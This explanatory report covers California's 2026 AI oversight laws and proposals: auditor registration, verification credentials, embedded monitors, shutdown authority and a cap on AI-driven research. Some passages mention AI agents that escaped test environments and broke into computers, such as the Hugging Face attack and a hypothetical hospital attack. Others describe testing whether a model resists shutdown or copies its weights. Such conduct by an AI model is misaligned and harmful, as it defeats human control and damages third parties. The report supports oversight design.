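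For example, the government might decide that no model should give a novice significant help in making a biological weapon. One private regulator might require long tests by biologists, while another might rely on automated tests and strict checks on customers. Alder could choose either regulator. If the second regulator's clients kept releasing models that gave such help, that regulator would lose its license.

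Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, has argued for a version he calls "private governance," which he compares to the supervision of banks. Fathom turned his proposal into a model bill for state legislatures, according to Weil. Supporters of both versions argue that private specialists work more closely with the technology than legislators do and can update their methods faster than a law can change.

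The theory addresses Weil's worry about lenient verifiers only if the government sets clear goals and checks whether the regulators meet them. California ended up setting no such goals.

### How SB 813 changed

SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In March 2025 its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan for certifying AI models. The attorney general would designate private organizations for three years at a time. These organizations would certify models that met their requirements and withdraw the certificate from any that stopped meeting them.

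The early bill made certification voluntary, but it would have given developers who obtained it an *affirmative defense* in lawsuits over injuries or property damage caused by a certified model. Such a defense can defeat a claim even if the plaintiff proves everything else. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described this protection as civil immunity.

| Version of SB 813 | Who would approve the private bodies | Effect of a certificate or audit in a lawsuit |
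|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The attorney general | A complete defense |
| Next major version | The attorney general, under rules on conflicts of interest | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, unless the plaintiff shows otherwise |
| Early commission versions | A new state commission | No special effect |
| After the July 2026 committee amendments | A new commission, which would also write safety standards | Relevant but not conclusive |
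| As signed, September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | Relevant but not conclusive |

Suppose an AI agent that Alder built shuts down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues. If Alder had a certificate under the March 2025 version, it could have won even if the hospital proved that Alder had been careless. Under the next version, the hospital could have won by proving carelessness, which people who sue for negligence usually have to do anyway, so the certificate would have given Alder much less protection. Under the law as signed, Alder can tell the court that it had an audit, and the judge or jury decides how much that matters.

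By the summer of 2026, SB 813 had become mainly a plan for a state commission to write two kinds of standards for AI systems. The minimum standards would be used to judge whether a system met state law, and the advanced standards to judge whether it went substantially further. Independent verification organizations would apply the advanced standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) described these organizations as "effectively super-auditors."

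The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough to judge standards for health care, finance, transportation and many other fields. In response, the committee suggested more staff or specialized working groups. On August 24, legislators removed the commission and the state's duty to write standards.

This removed the part of the original theory that was supposed to keep private regulators honest. A verifier applying for California's credential will propose its own benchmarks and methods. The state will decide whether the verifier seems competent and independent, but it will not set a safety level for the verifier to enforce.

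### What California enacted

Newsom signed SB 813 and its companion bill, AB 1405, on September 9, 2026. Neither law requires a company to get an audit, and SB 813 explicitly rules out audits as a condition of developing, selling or using AI in the state. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is therefore misleading.

From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Newsom has since ordered the agency to open the registry in 2027.

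An earlier draft of AB 1405 covered only audits required by state law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*. A registry limited to those audits might have stayed nearly empty, because as of July 2026 California had not enacted a law requiring an independent AI audit, and legislators had removed audit clauses from at least three bills, including SB 53. The final definition also covers voluntary audits, such as a check on whether a company is following its SB 53 plan.

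Registration is much less demanding than a license. An auditor must list its qualifications, the laws it audits against, the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about its accuracy, but it does not have to pass a test. The real requirements apply during the audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the main rules on independence:

- The auditor may not have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though a reasonable fee does not count as one.
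- It may not audit its own work.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job at the company while working on the audit.
- Nobody may work on an audit within 12 months of leaving a company job with material responsibility for its subject.

Earlier versions of the third rule were stronger and barred an auditor from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, someone could accept a job at Alder within days of finishing its audit.

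The auditor must report what the audit covered, what it found and how the company could fix each deficiency. The auditor must also report whether the company followed its internal safety standards, to the extent the audit covers them. Most usefully, the auditor must describe gaps in the evidence and in their access. If Alder did not let the auditor see its test logs, the auditor would have to report that.

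However, the auditor has to give this report only to the company. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. Alder could commission an audit that finds many failures and keep the report private.

Licensed accountants can meet the rules on independence and report contents by following their own profession's standards. Nonprofits that test AI models have no such alternative, which may give accounting firms an advantage. The law could also affect nonprofits that charge nothing, because it applies to anyone who "conducts" a covered audit for someone else. METR's reviews of Anthropic's arguments about risk probably would not count as covered audits, since they are not about compliance with state law. Its test of OpenAI's monitoring might count if OpenAI relied on that monitoring to follow its SB 53 plan.

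The state may investigate complaints about an auditor, remove it from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Complaints about accountants go to the state accountancy board. AB 1405 sets no fines of its own.

SB 813 adds the voluntary credential. The agency must decide what an auditor has to show to become an independent verification organization, and must consider the auditor's ability to assess risks, its technical staff and its independence from the companies it assesses. A verifier may charge market rates, but its fee may not depend on its findings. Every year it must report to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. The agency can suspend or remove a verifier for reasons that include conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity.

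| | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| Must a company get an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028, if it is a large frontier developer | No |
| Must the auditor register? | No | Yes, from 2029; a further credential is optional |
| Waiting period for former employees | None | 12 months, if they had material responsibility for the subject of the audit |
| Who must receive the report? | The company gets all of it; the state and the public get a redacted copy | Only the company |
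| What happens to a bad auditor? | The act sets no penalty | Possible removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general |

The laws might work better together than separately. An auditor who checked OpenAI's plan for Illinois, for example, would be checking the same document that binds the company in California. An AI company could hire a California-registered auditor for its Illinois audit, and would then have to publish a redacted report. Under SB 813, the agency must also accept audits made for similar requirements where practicable. But companies do not have to combine the laws in this way, and California's independence rules may not apply to an audit made only for Illinois.

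### What an audit is worth in court

Under SB 813's remaining rule on lawsuits, the fact that an audit "has been performed" under a standard identified through the law is relevant but not conclusive when someone sues over harm caused by an AI system. Mondaq calls the exact meaning unclear and suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

The rule could help either side because it applies to any audit, whatever the result. If the auditor had warned Alder that its agents could escape their test environment, and Alder did nothing before one of them attacked the hospital, the audit would help the hospital show that Alder knew about the danger. If the auditor had instead found the same controls sound, Alder could argue that it had been careful. Courts would probably have considered such evidence anyway, so the rule's practical effect may be small.

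It is also unclear which audits qualify. The rule covers audits conducted under an "identified" standard, but legislators removed the commission that would have written the standards. The Business Software Alliance's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter sent the day after that change, pointed out that the bill did not specify who identifies a standard or how a court should decide whether it applies. The final text does not answer either question. The rule also does not mention credentialed verifiers, so an ordinary registered auditor might provide the same legal benefit.

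The alliance also complained that companies might feel forced to get audits to defend themselves in court. It asked for a guarantee that nobody could use the absence of an audit to establish negligence. The final law provides only that failing to comply with a standard does not by itself create liability. If most large developers get audits, a jury might well wonder why one of them did not. People who want more audits would see that pressure as an advantage of the law.

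The companies that most need an audit may feel the least pressure to get one. A developer that trusts its controls can expect a favorable report, while one that suspects serious problems has a reason to avoid documenting them, because a court might order it to hand over the report. Voluntary audits could therefore make the industry look safer than it is.

Illinois avoids this problem by requiring the audit and offering no legal protection in return. Its law leaves companies' other legal duties in place, and Cooley warns that audit findings could become evidence against them. Connecticut's approach is closer to the early SB 813. Weil wrote that under a pilot program enacted in 2026, the state may approve up to five verification organizations, whose certificates would help a company in court but not shield it completely.

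### Who supported the laws

The Business Software Alliance opposed SB 813 even after the August amendments. It argued that California should decide which uses of AI need outside checks before regulating the people who carry them out. A year earlier, it had opposed mandatory audits under SB 53, partly because there were few established ways to choose a competent auditor. These positions are circular if they mean that the state needs qualified auditors before it can require audits, and an audit requirement before it can qualify auditors.

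The alliance would answer that international bodies should develop the standards, and that companies can assess their own risks in the meantime. It also made the fair point that SB 813 does not require verifiers to have minimum experience or independently tested methods, even though customers and courts may trust the state's credential.

TechNet feared a patchwork of state rules and cited similar proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. It and three other trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, had also written that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and that auditors should be certified professionals bound by clear standards. The Assembly committee took this to explain why California's audit bills kept failing. On that reading, the industry's argument supported AB 1405, even though the industry opposed the bill.

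OpenAI is a member of the Business Software Alliance but took the opposite position. In September it backed both the bill on independent assessments and the one on auditors, while calling for mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. It had already endorsed SB 315 in Illinois. OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said that clear expectations about safety and accountability mattered more as AI became more capable.

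OpenAI's record in Illinois is mixed. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reported that the company had earlier supported another bill there, which would have shielded AI developers from liability for catastrophes. Lehane later called supporting the whole bill an oversight and said OpenAI had never supported the liability shield.

OpenAI and Anthropic may also have accepted the Illinois law because another law like California's is easier to comply with than an entirely different one. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that lawmakers, at the urging of industry lobbyists, wanted similar state laws to serve as a "de facto" national standard. That does not explain why the two companies accepted the audit requirement, which made the Illinois law different. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement in the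 RAISE Act, but it was dropped after months of negotiations that the industry strongly influenced, according to the NYU Stern center.

Safety groups mostly supported SB 813, although some of their reasons no longer fit the final law. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill for creating a permanent commission that could keep safety standards up to date. Encode wanted the Legislature to appoint some of the commissioners to keep the governor from having too much influence. Legislators agreed in July but dropped the proposed commission in August. The alliance also argued that the state had no reliable way of showing who was qualified to test advanced AI, and that argument still applies. In Illinois, advocates welcomed SB 315 but called it only a first step.

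Anthropic says it was the first AI lab to support SB 315. In July it was not registered as a supporter or opponent of SB 813. The company has come to favor stronger outside checks. In 2024 it expected some form of outside testing to become compulsory eventually, but thought that industry and government should first learn what worked. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the dangers were now "clearly here" and that the government should be able to block the release of an unsafe model.

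In its detailed proposal from the same month, Anthropic asks for more than either state requires. Evaluators would get access to a company's most capable models and an unredacted copy of its latest risk report. An Illinois auditor will be able to say whether a company kept its promises, but these evaluators would also have to publish their own view of whether the report's conclusions were sound and its redactions justified. The company could stop them only from revealing confidential information. Anthropic also wants governments to consider licensing evaluators and to arrange public or pooled funding for them.

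## Monitors inside the companies and standards set by the state

If an auditor visits Alder, the imaginary company with the precise safety plan, every March, and Alder's staff start using a dangerous unreleased model in April, the auditor might not hear about it for eleven months. An *embedded monitor*, an outside examiner stationed in the company with continuing access to its staff, systems and records, could find out within days. In September 2026 Newsom asked his officials whether California should require such monitors, and in November they recommended something close to it. They also recommended that the state set its own safety standards, so that outsiders would no longer judge companies only against the companies' own plans.

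### What a monitor adds to an audit

A monitor who stays with one company also learns what is normal there. If Alder's biology team has always repeated its tests on the final version of a model, a monitor who has watched several releases will notice if the team skips them. A new auditor might see tidy records and have no reason to ask whether the tests were repeated.

A monitor can also see decisions before they are final. In *Send Them In*, Leicht argues that many of the worst risks come from choices made inside a company, such as how to set up a training run, and that the critical moment for government to step in may come long before a release. He imagines a few people from an outside organization who read OpenAI's internal messages, sit in its cafeteria, look through its logs and ask to talk to its executives.

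Suppose Alder's managers decide in May to leave internet access on during hacking tests. A monitor could object right away, while there was still time to change the decision, but a yearly auditor might not report that it was a mistake until the following March.

Leicht's monitors would have little power of their own. They would report what they saw to the government, which would have to decide what to do. Peter Wills, in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), favors public supervisors with wide discretion and suggests letting them block, delay or reverse a model's release. Some such power seems necessary, at least as a threat, because Alder's managers could ignore a monitor's objection if they knew the monitor could only write a report.

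### Resident inspectors and bank examiners

Two American industries already have monitors of this kind. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors have offices at the power plants they watch. Teams of examiners monitor large banks all year, and some work in the banks' buildings. In *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, Michael Bennett describes how these systems work and asks what AI regulators could copy.

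Supervisors in both industries can demand almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff. They can also require employees to discuss business only on company email and phones, so that there is a record to examine. Large banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and the supervisors spend most of their time reading them. Supervisors also meet regularly with executives to ask how they became comfortable with particular decisions, and occasionally examine one subject in depth.

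Bank supervisors mainly check how well a bank manages its risks, and the bank remains responsible for those risks. A similar supervisor at Alder would start by asking questions such as who reviews the test results and whether that person can delay a release. If a result surprised the supervisor, they might then try to repeat the test.

There is some evidence that this kind of supervision works. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get more of their supervisors' time than similar banks in districts with larger banks. The economists Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared the two groups. They found that the banks that received more attention did not grow more slowly or earn less, and their loans were less risky.

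But inspectors who work on site can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. The damage had built up over years while resident inspectors were at the plant. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, later found that inspectors had known about signs of leaks and corrosion but had not recognized their importance. Monitors at AI companies could easily make the same mistake, since even the people who build the models often can't tell which odd behavior matters.

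Monitors also depend on the company to select and organize what they read, because no team could read everything. And two executives who want to keep a secret can talk in private. Bennett replies that evasion is an even bigger problem for every other kind of regulation, since nobody else has as much access. That seems right, but a company with an embedded monitor could still mislead the public, and people might trust the company more because of the monitor.

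### Growing too close

Bennett accepts that continuous supervision makes supervisors more likely to become lenient. Supervisors who spend years with the same people may come to see things as those people do, especially if the company's staff are better paid and more admired. Some also hope to work for the company one day. Because supervisors have wide discretion and do most of their work in secret, outsiders have trouble noticing when this happens.

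In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review of how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. The review found that its supervisors had deferred too much to the banks.

The polluting factories in Gujarat corrupted their auditors mainly through money, and a central fund could deal with that. Paying a monitor from a central fund would not stop the monitor from making friends. Wills lists other remedies from banking and nuclear power, including:

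- moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years;
- making them wait several years before taking a job with a company they supervised;
- examining the same question at several companies at once;
- dividing the work between agencies, or having another organization review it.

Monitors who moved often would lose the knowledge of one company that makes them useful, and five years is a very long time in AI. ChatGPT did not exist five years before Newsom's order. Comparing companies looks more promising. If one team examined how all five of the largest developers restrict their agents' internet access, it would soon see whether one company's monitor had been accepting a weaker answer than the others.

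Leicht thinks the danger of capture is greatest now, while companies can still choose whether to let evaluators in. If the government guaranteed access, evaluators could be more adversarial. Guaranteed access would have helped METR, which let companies withdraw from its pilot study without public notice because it needed their goodwill. Leicht admits that it would not remove the social pressure.

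### Does a monitor need a desk in the building?

Bennett argues that people pay too much attention to whether supervisors are physically present. In his view, effective supervision depends on the right to demand information, the authority to act on it, a steady flow of reports, and a team devoted to one company, while where the team works is a practical detail. Nuclear inspectors need to be at the plant because they watch physical equipment, but bank supervisors can do almost everything remotely. British regulators generally do not post staff permanently in banks, though one of the American bank regulators does.

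He expects AI to be more like banking, since a monitor can read test logs or attend a meeting from another city. But he thinks work with a model's weights should take place at the company's offices, so that nobody has to send a copy elsewhere. METR and Redwood Research worked on site at OpenAI for a similar reason, using devices that never left the building.

Bennett is probably right about most of this. An inspector with an office at Alder but no right to see its logs would learn less than someone in Sacramento who could read them every day. But he may underestimate how much people will say in person that they would not write down. A worried engineer might talk to a monitor over lunch but not on a company video call.

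Dedicated teams would require many people. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight most important bank holding companies. At the same rate, the five AI developers that the San Francisco Public Press listed in 2025 would need 75 to 100 monitors, far more people than METR employs.

It is also unclear who should employ the monitors. Leicht prefers private evaluators, partly because the federal government lacks the expertise and partly because he thinks permanent government officials inside private companies would be too intrusive. He points out that the Chinese Communist Party does something like this. But the government would still need officials who could tell whether the private evaluators were doing the job well.

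GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* considers other objections to supervision: the supervisors' job might keep growing until they neglect the worst risks, sharing information could create security weaknesses, and supervisors might use their discretion arbitrarily. GovAI takes these objections seriously but does not think any is strong enough to rule out supervision. California's plan partly avoids the problem of a growing job because it deals only with catastrophic risk.

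### Whole-lab inspection

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes the most intrusive kind of monitoring. Under "whole-lab inspection," inspectors from the United States and China would work inside each other's leading AI companies to check that neither country was breaking an agreement to slow down.

The inspectors could walk around offices and data centers and question employees. They could also read, but not change, the company's internal messages, work logs, code and records of how it uses its chips. AI agents would help them search this material for possible violations. The proposal relies on monitoring systems the companies already operate, so it would not need new technology.

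With this access, inspectors could check limits that are hard to check from outside. They could look at the jobs using the most computing power and see whether AI agents were designing new models. They could also check how long agents worked unsupervised, whether agents could start training runs by themselves, and whether a data center meant only for running models was also used to train them.

Companies would object that foreign inspectors could steal their trade secrets. *AI Frontiers* answers that both governments can steal those secrets already, because employees move between companies, share research freely at work and are vulnerable to bribery and hacking. This is only partly convincing, because an inspector would have permission to read nearly all of the secrets, while a spy might steal some and be caught trying to steal others.

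This objection applies less to a state program, because California would not need to invite Chinese inspectors. The proposal is useful to the state mainly because it shows in detail how an inspector could check a limit on AI doing AI research, which California officials later recommended.

### The four questions in Newsom's order

Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* on September 18, 2026, after that summer's break-ins by AI agents. The order required the Government Operations Agency to send him recommendations by November 16, 2026. By May 1, 2027, the agency must publish the criteria for becoming an independent verification organization, the credential created by SB 813, and by December 1, 2027, it must set up the registry of AI auditors under AB 1405.

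The recommendations had to cover at least four possible changes to state law. Newsom asked whether each was technically feasible and likely to work. CalMatters noted that some resembled parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

| What Newsom asked about in September | What officials recommended in November |
|---|---|
| Placing verifiers on site at every large frontier developer to carry out periodic audits and evaluations | Continuing oversight by verifiers that the state licenses |
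| Having outsiders verify safety plans, transparency reports and risk assessments, against standards a verifier considers adequate | Verification against minimum standards that the state sets |
| A "kill switch" for frontier models, which a verifier would keep checking | Tested shutdown plans, and state power to order a shutdown in an emergency |
| Wider reporting of incidents in which a company loses control of its models | Reports of any loss of control, most of them within 48 hours |

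The agency's 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated November 16. Newsom released it in Washington two days later and called it a template for federal regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). The agency had consulted Cal OES, the state's emergency agency, and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield.

### What officials decided about monitors

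Newsom had asked about on-site verifiers who would conduct periodic audits, but officials emphasized continuous oversight. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the recommendation as "mandatory ongoing third-party oversight" at every stage of training, development and deployment. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, described it as "mandatory embedded evaluators" in *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026).

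Neither description makes clear whether verifiers would have a permanent office in each company. If Bennett is right, an office matters less than what verifiers could see and how often, so periodic audits by people with a desk at Alder would have given it the less useful part of embedded monitoring, which is on-site presence.

Under the recommendations, verifiers would turn the state's standards into test procedures, have sufficient access to the models, and send the state their findings without redactions, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. By contrast, in Illinois the company will redact the audit report before the state sees it, and Anthropic and OpenAI have kept some power to redact what METR publishes about them. Under California's plan, a company could no longer hide a verifier's most damaging finding from the government, though the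 public might still not see it.

Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the companies would also have to prove that they complied. Suppose Birch, the imaginary company with the vague plan, has no record of whether it tested a model before release. Today the attorney general would have to show that Birch didn't test the model. Under the proposal, Birch would have to show that it did, and if it couldn't, a court could stop it from developing further models until it demonstrated compliance.

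The state could revoke the license of a verifier that lacked independence or expertise. Weil's objection still applies, because officials would need a lot of expertise to recognize a lenient verifier. Unredacted findings would at least give them evidence to examine.

Officials did not decide who should choose and pay the verifiers. They suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations itself, but Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI noted that they had explicitly left the main choices to the Legislature. This gap is significant because the results from Gujarat suggest that a verifier Alder picks and pays could become lenient, however much access the law provides.

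CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that officials want to help fund CalCompute, a public computing service, with a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay their auditors. This smaller recommendation seems to depend on companies continuing to pay those fees. The surcharge would add slightly more to the price of a thorough audit than to that of a quick one, which is the wrong incentive, though a small surcharge would probably make little difference.

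### From the company's plan to a public standard

SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that this is meant to let the state collect evidence before it writes rules that might not work. The November recommendations would keep each company's plan but add minimum standards set by someone outside the company.

Suppose the state required outsiders to get at least 15 working days with a model's final version before release. Alder promised 20 days and allowed 18. Birch promised to test "as appropriate" and had its own staff test for a week. An auditor comparing each company with its own plan would find that Alder had broken its promise and might have nothing to report about Birch. Under the state's standard, Alder would pass and Birch would fail, which is the right result if the audit is meant to find the less careful company.

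A standard would also give companies less reason to write vague plans. Birch could not avoid the 15-day minimum by promising nothing. But a company that promised more could still get into trouble for breaking its word, so some might cut their promises to exactly 15 days.

In September, Newsom had asked about a different arrangement, in which a verifier would decide which standards were adequate. A verifier that competes for clients and chooses its own standards could be lenient both in the standards it chooses and in how it applies them. The recommendation to have the state set the minimum would stop verifiers from choosing standards below it. It would also restore the state's duty to write standards, which legislators had dropped from SB 813 three months earlier.

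Writing the standards will be difficult. Bennett points out that AI developers lack the widely accepted measures of risk that nuclear engineers and banks have, such as the expected frequency of damage to a reactor's core. The state could probably start with things people can count or inspect, such as days of testing, protection of model weights and records of who approved a release. It would be much harder to set a limit on how much help a model may give with a biological weapon.

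Officials recommended that the state draw on existing national and international standards, and Wiblin says they also cited the work of Guidelight AI Standards with approval.

The standards might also apply to more companies than SB 53's safety-plan requirement does. AVERI, the nonprofit that promotes audits, welcomed a recommendation that companies spending heavily on AI research should count as large frontier developers whatever their revenue. That would address part of the complaint about DeepSeek, since a company can build a dangerous model before it has any revenue.

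### Incident reports and emergency shutdowns

The recommendations would require companies to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face, which the state said fell short of SB 53's threshold. They would also cut the deadline for most reports from 15 days to 48 hours and give contractors and former employees whistleblower protection.

Each company would also need a tested plan for shutting down its models, and a verifier would have to check the plan. Testers would look for ways a shutdown might fail, such as the model resisting it, the model copying its weights to another computer, or an intruder taking over the shutdown controls.

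If a company could not or would not contain a dangerous model, the state could order a shutdown. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would take effect at once, but the company could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it in the meantime. The state would have to use the least restrictive measure that would work and lift the order when the danger passed. Cal OES would then investigate what had happened.

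Suppose Alder's agents start breaking into hospitals' computers. The state might be able to stop the attack by ordering Alder to cut the agents off from the internet, without shutting down a model that millions of people use for other work. If so, the rule on restrictive measures would require the narrower order.

The power to order a shutdown would be useful only if the state learned of the danger in time. If California is right that OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only days later, even a 48-hour deadline would have been too slow, because it would have started after the attack ended. The risk of such delays is one of the best arguments for embedded monitors who can report directly to the state, though they too would have had to notice that the agents had escaped. A shutdown order also can't delete copies of a model that have already left the company's computers.

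### A cap on AI doing AI research

Officials recommended limiting *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design more capable successors with little or no human help, although Newsom had not asked about this. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. If the state judged the risk unacceptable, it could cap that share.

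The concern comes partly from inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the federal government to build the ability to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a think tank. METR later found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which makes the concern harder to dismiss.

Bullock was surprised that page six of the report contained what he called a ban on recursive self-improvement. The governor's summary describes only the authority to impose a cap, which officials could have for years without using.

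The cap would be hard to write into law. If an AI agent improves the software that Alder uses both to serve customers and to train models, Alder could call the work product development. Wiblin, who supports the cap, warns that the definition must prevent companies from relabeling such research. Inspectors with access to Alder's code and chip records could detect much of this relabeling, but someone who read only its quarterly reports could not.

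A limit on the share of computing power would also loosen as a company grew. Suppose the state capped AI-driven research at 10% of Alder's computing power. With 100,000 chips, Alder could use 10,000 for that research. If it doubled its chips the next year, it could use 20,000, and better algorithms might let it do more with each chip. The state would have to keep lowering the share or limit the total.

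### Reactions

Anthropic welcomed the recommendations warmly but in general terms. Its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 working group, said the company was encouraged to see the discussion of independent evaluation move forward. His statement does not amount to endorsing a cap on Anthropic's own research.

The companies have already largely accepted the principle of outside checks. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta signed an accord with President Trump in September under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, whereas California's plan would not allow a company to turn the verifiers away.

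The governor's office published a collection of favorable reactions to the report, some of which included reservations. Bullock praised the section on incident reports but said a lot would depend on the exact wording of the law. Andrew Freedman of Fathom called the report a detailed roadmap and expected disagreements about cost, timing and the powers of the states. CalMatters pointed out that officials had addressed only catastrophic risk, leaving out harms such as discrimination by automated systems, job losses and threats to children's mental health. The report's coauthors replied that auditors who learn to test for catastrophic risk will make it easier to test for other harms later.

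Wiblin expects companies to challenge any resulting law in court. They might argue that it restricts free speech, that California is regulating beyond its borders, or that an immediate shutdown order denies them due process. The provisions for court review and the least restrictive measure should help the state answer the due process argument.

### What would have to happen next

None of the recommendations is binding, and the state cannot order a shutdown or impose a cap of this kind until the Legislature passes a law. On November 23, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). On December 1, he said that four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills and that he would issue another executive order the following week to help agencies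 prepare (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). State Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and State Senator Josh Becker a bill to pace AI development.

The new Legislature will not be sworn in until December 7, so Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably have to get the bills passed. During the campaign, Becerra would not commit to firm policies on AI safety, including two of the requirements in Newsom's order, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). But after the election, in November, he called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority.

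Becerra did not mention the cap on AI-driven research. He said he would "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to," so he could still allow one. But the cap seems the recommendation most likely to be dropped, since it would restrain the companies most directly and is the hardest to define.

When a law takes effect will depend on how it is passed. A bill passed by the ordinary procedure in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but it needs two-thirds of both houses. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats, so a small group of them could demand a weaker bill in return for their votes. Newsom has said that a law passed in a special session would take effect immediately. According to Wiblin, a special session would require only a simple majority, but the law would take effect about three months after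 the session ended.

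## The case for compulsory outside checks and the objections to it

Before California's legislators can turn the November recommendations into law, they have to decide whether outside checks should be compulsory at all. Supporters rarely set out the whole argument in one place, but most of them rely on five premises:

1. Developers gain by understating the risk from their models.
2. Voluntary checks will not reach the companies that most need them.
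3. Outsiders with enough access can detect the problems that matter.
4. What they find will change how companies behave.
5. The benefits exceed the costs.

The argument depends on both the third and fourth premises, because audits are a waste of money if auditors can't find anything important or companies ignore what they find. It doesn't need the first premise, since a company with no reason to understate a risk can still be wrong about it.

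### 1. Developers gain by understating risk

Brundage and colleagues argue that a developer wants to release its model quickly but also has to judge whether the model is safe enough. Its safety staff may therefore come under pressure to test less or approve early. Freedman and Hadfield compare this with aviation, where Boeing would not decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly. Boeing is an awkward example, because Brundage and colleagues cite its 737 MAX disasters as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

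The usual objection to compulsory checks is that companies already have strong reasons to find dangers before they cause harm. A company whose AI agents attack a hospital can lose lawsuits, customers and investors. Liability and reputation probably do make companies more careful about accidents of ordinary size, as long as somebody discovers what happened.

They work much less well for the largest disasters, because a company's owners can't lose more than the company is worth. Suppose Alder, the imaginary company with the precise safety plan, is worth $50 billion. It could spend $20 million a year on a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one in 10,000. The safeguard is worth $100 million a year to society but only $5 million to Alder's owners. Alder therefore has a financial reason to skip it and to describe the danger as remote.

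Real companies don't always hide danger. Anthropic, for example, raised its published rating of the risk from misalignment in August 2026. But Brundage and colleagues also give a reason for outside checks that doesn't depend on bad motives. Members of close-knit teams tend to keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings, and an outsider is more likely to challenge the team.

### 2. Voluntary checks will not reach the companies that most need them

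Freedman and Hadfield wrote that a system that depends on voluntary transparency "is not a safety system." Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* also calls for audits by certified outside groups, with serious penalties for companies that don't comply. Some in the industry agree. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that a top OpenAI executive had endorsed compulsory outside reviews.

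One objection to compulsory checks is that the leading companies already invite assessors. METR's researchers work at Anthropic with nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff, and the heads of five large developers have signed an accord that provides for outside assessment. Compulsory audits could also reduce outsiders' access. Illinois law entitles an auditor to documents but does not mention interviews or access to models. A company that had paid for the required audit might decide it had done enough and stop inviting evaluators who see much more. There is no evidence of this yet, and legislators could lower the risk by requiring better access for auditors.

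The stronger reply is that an invited assessor has to accept the host's terms. For example, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could answer only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

Reuters reported, in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that the original plan was for two days. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third and last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also said that worry about deterring companies from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had affected their drafting and redaction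 decisions. The investigation was therefore somewhat gentler because it was voluntary, even though it was one of the most serious of its kind so far.

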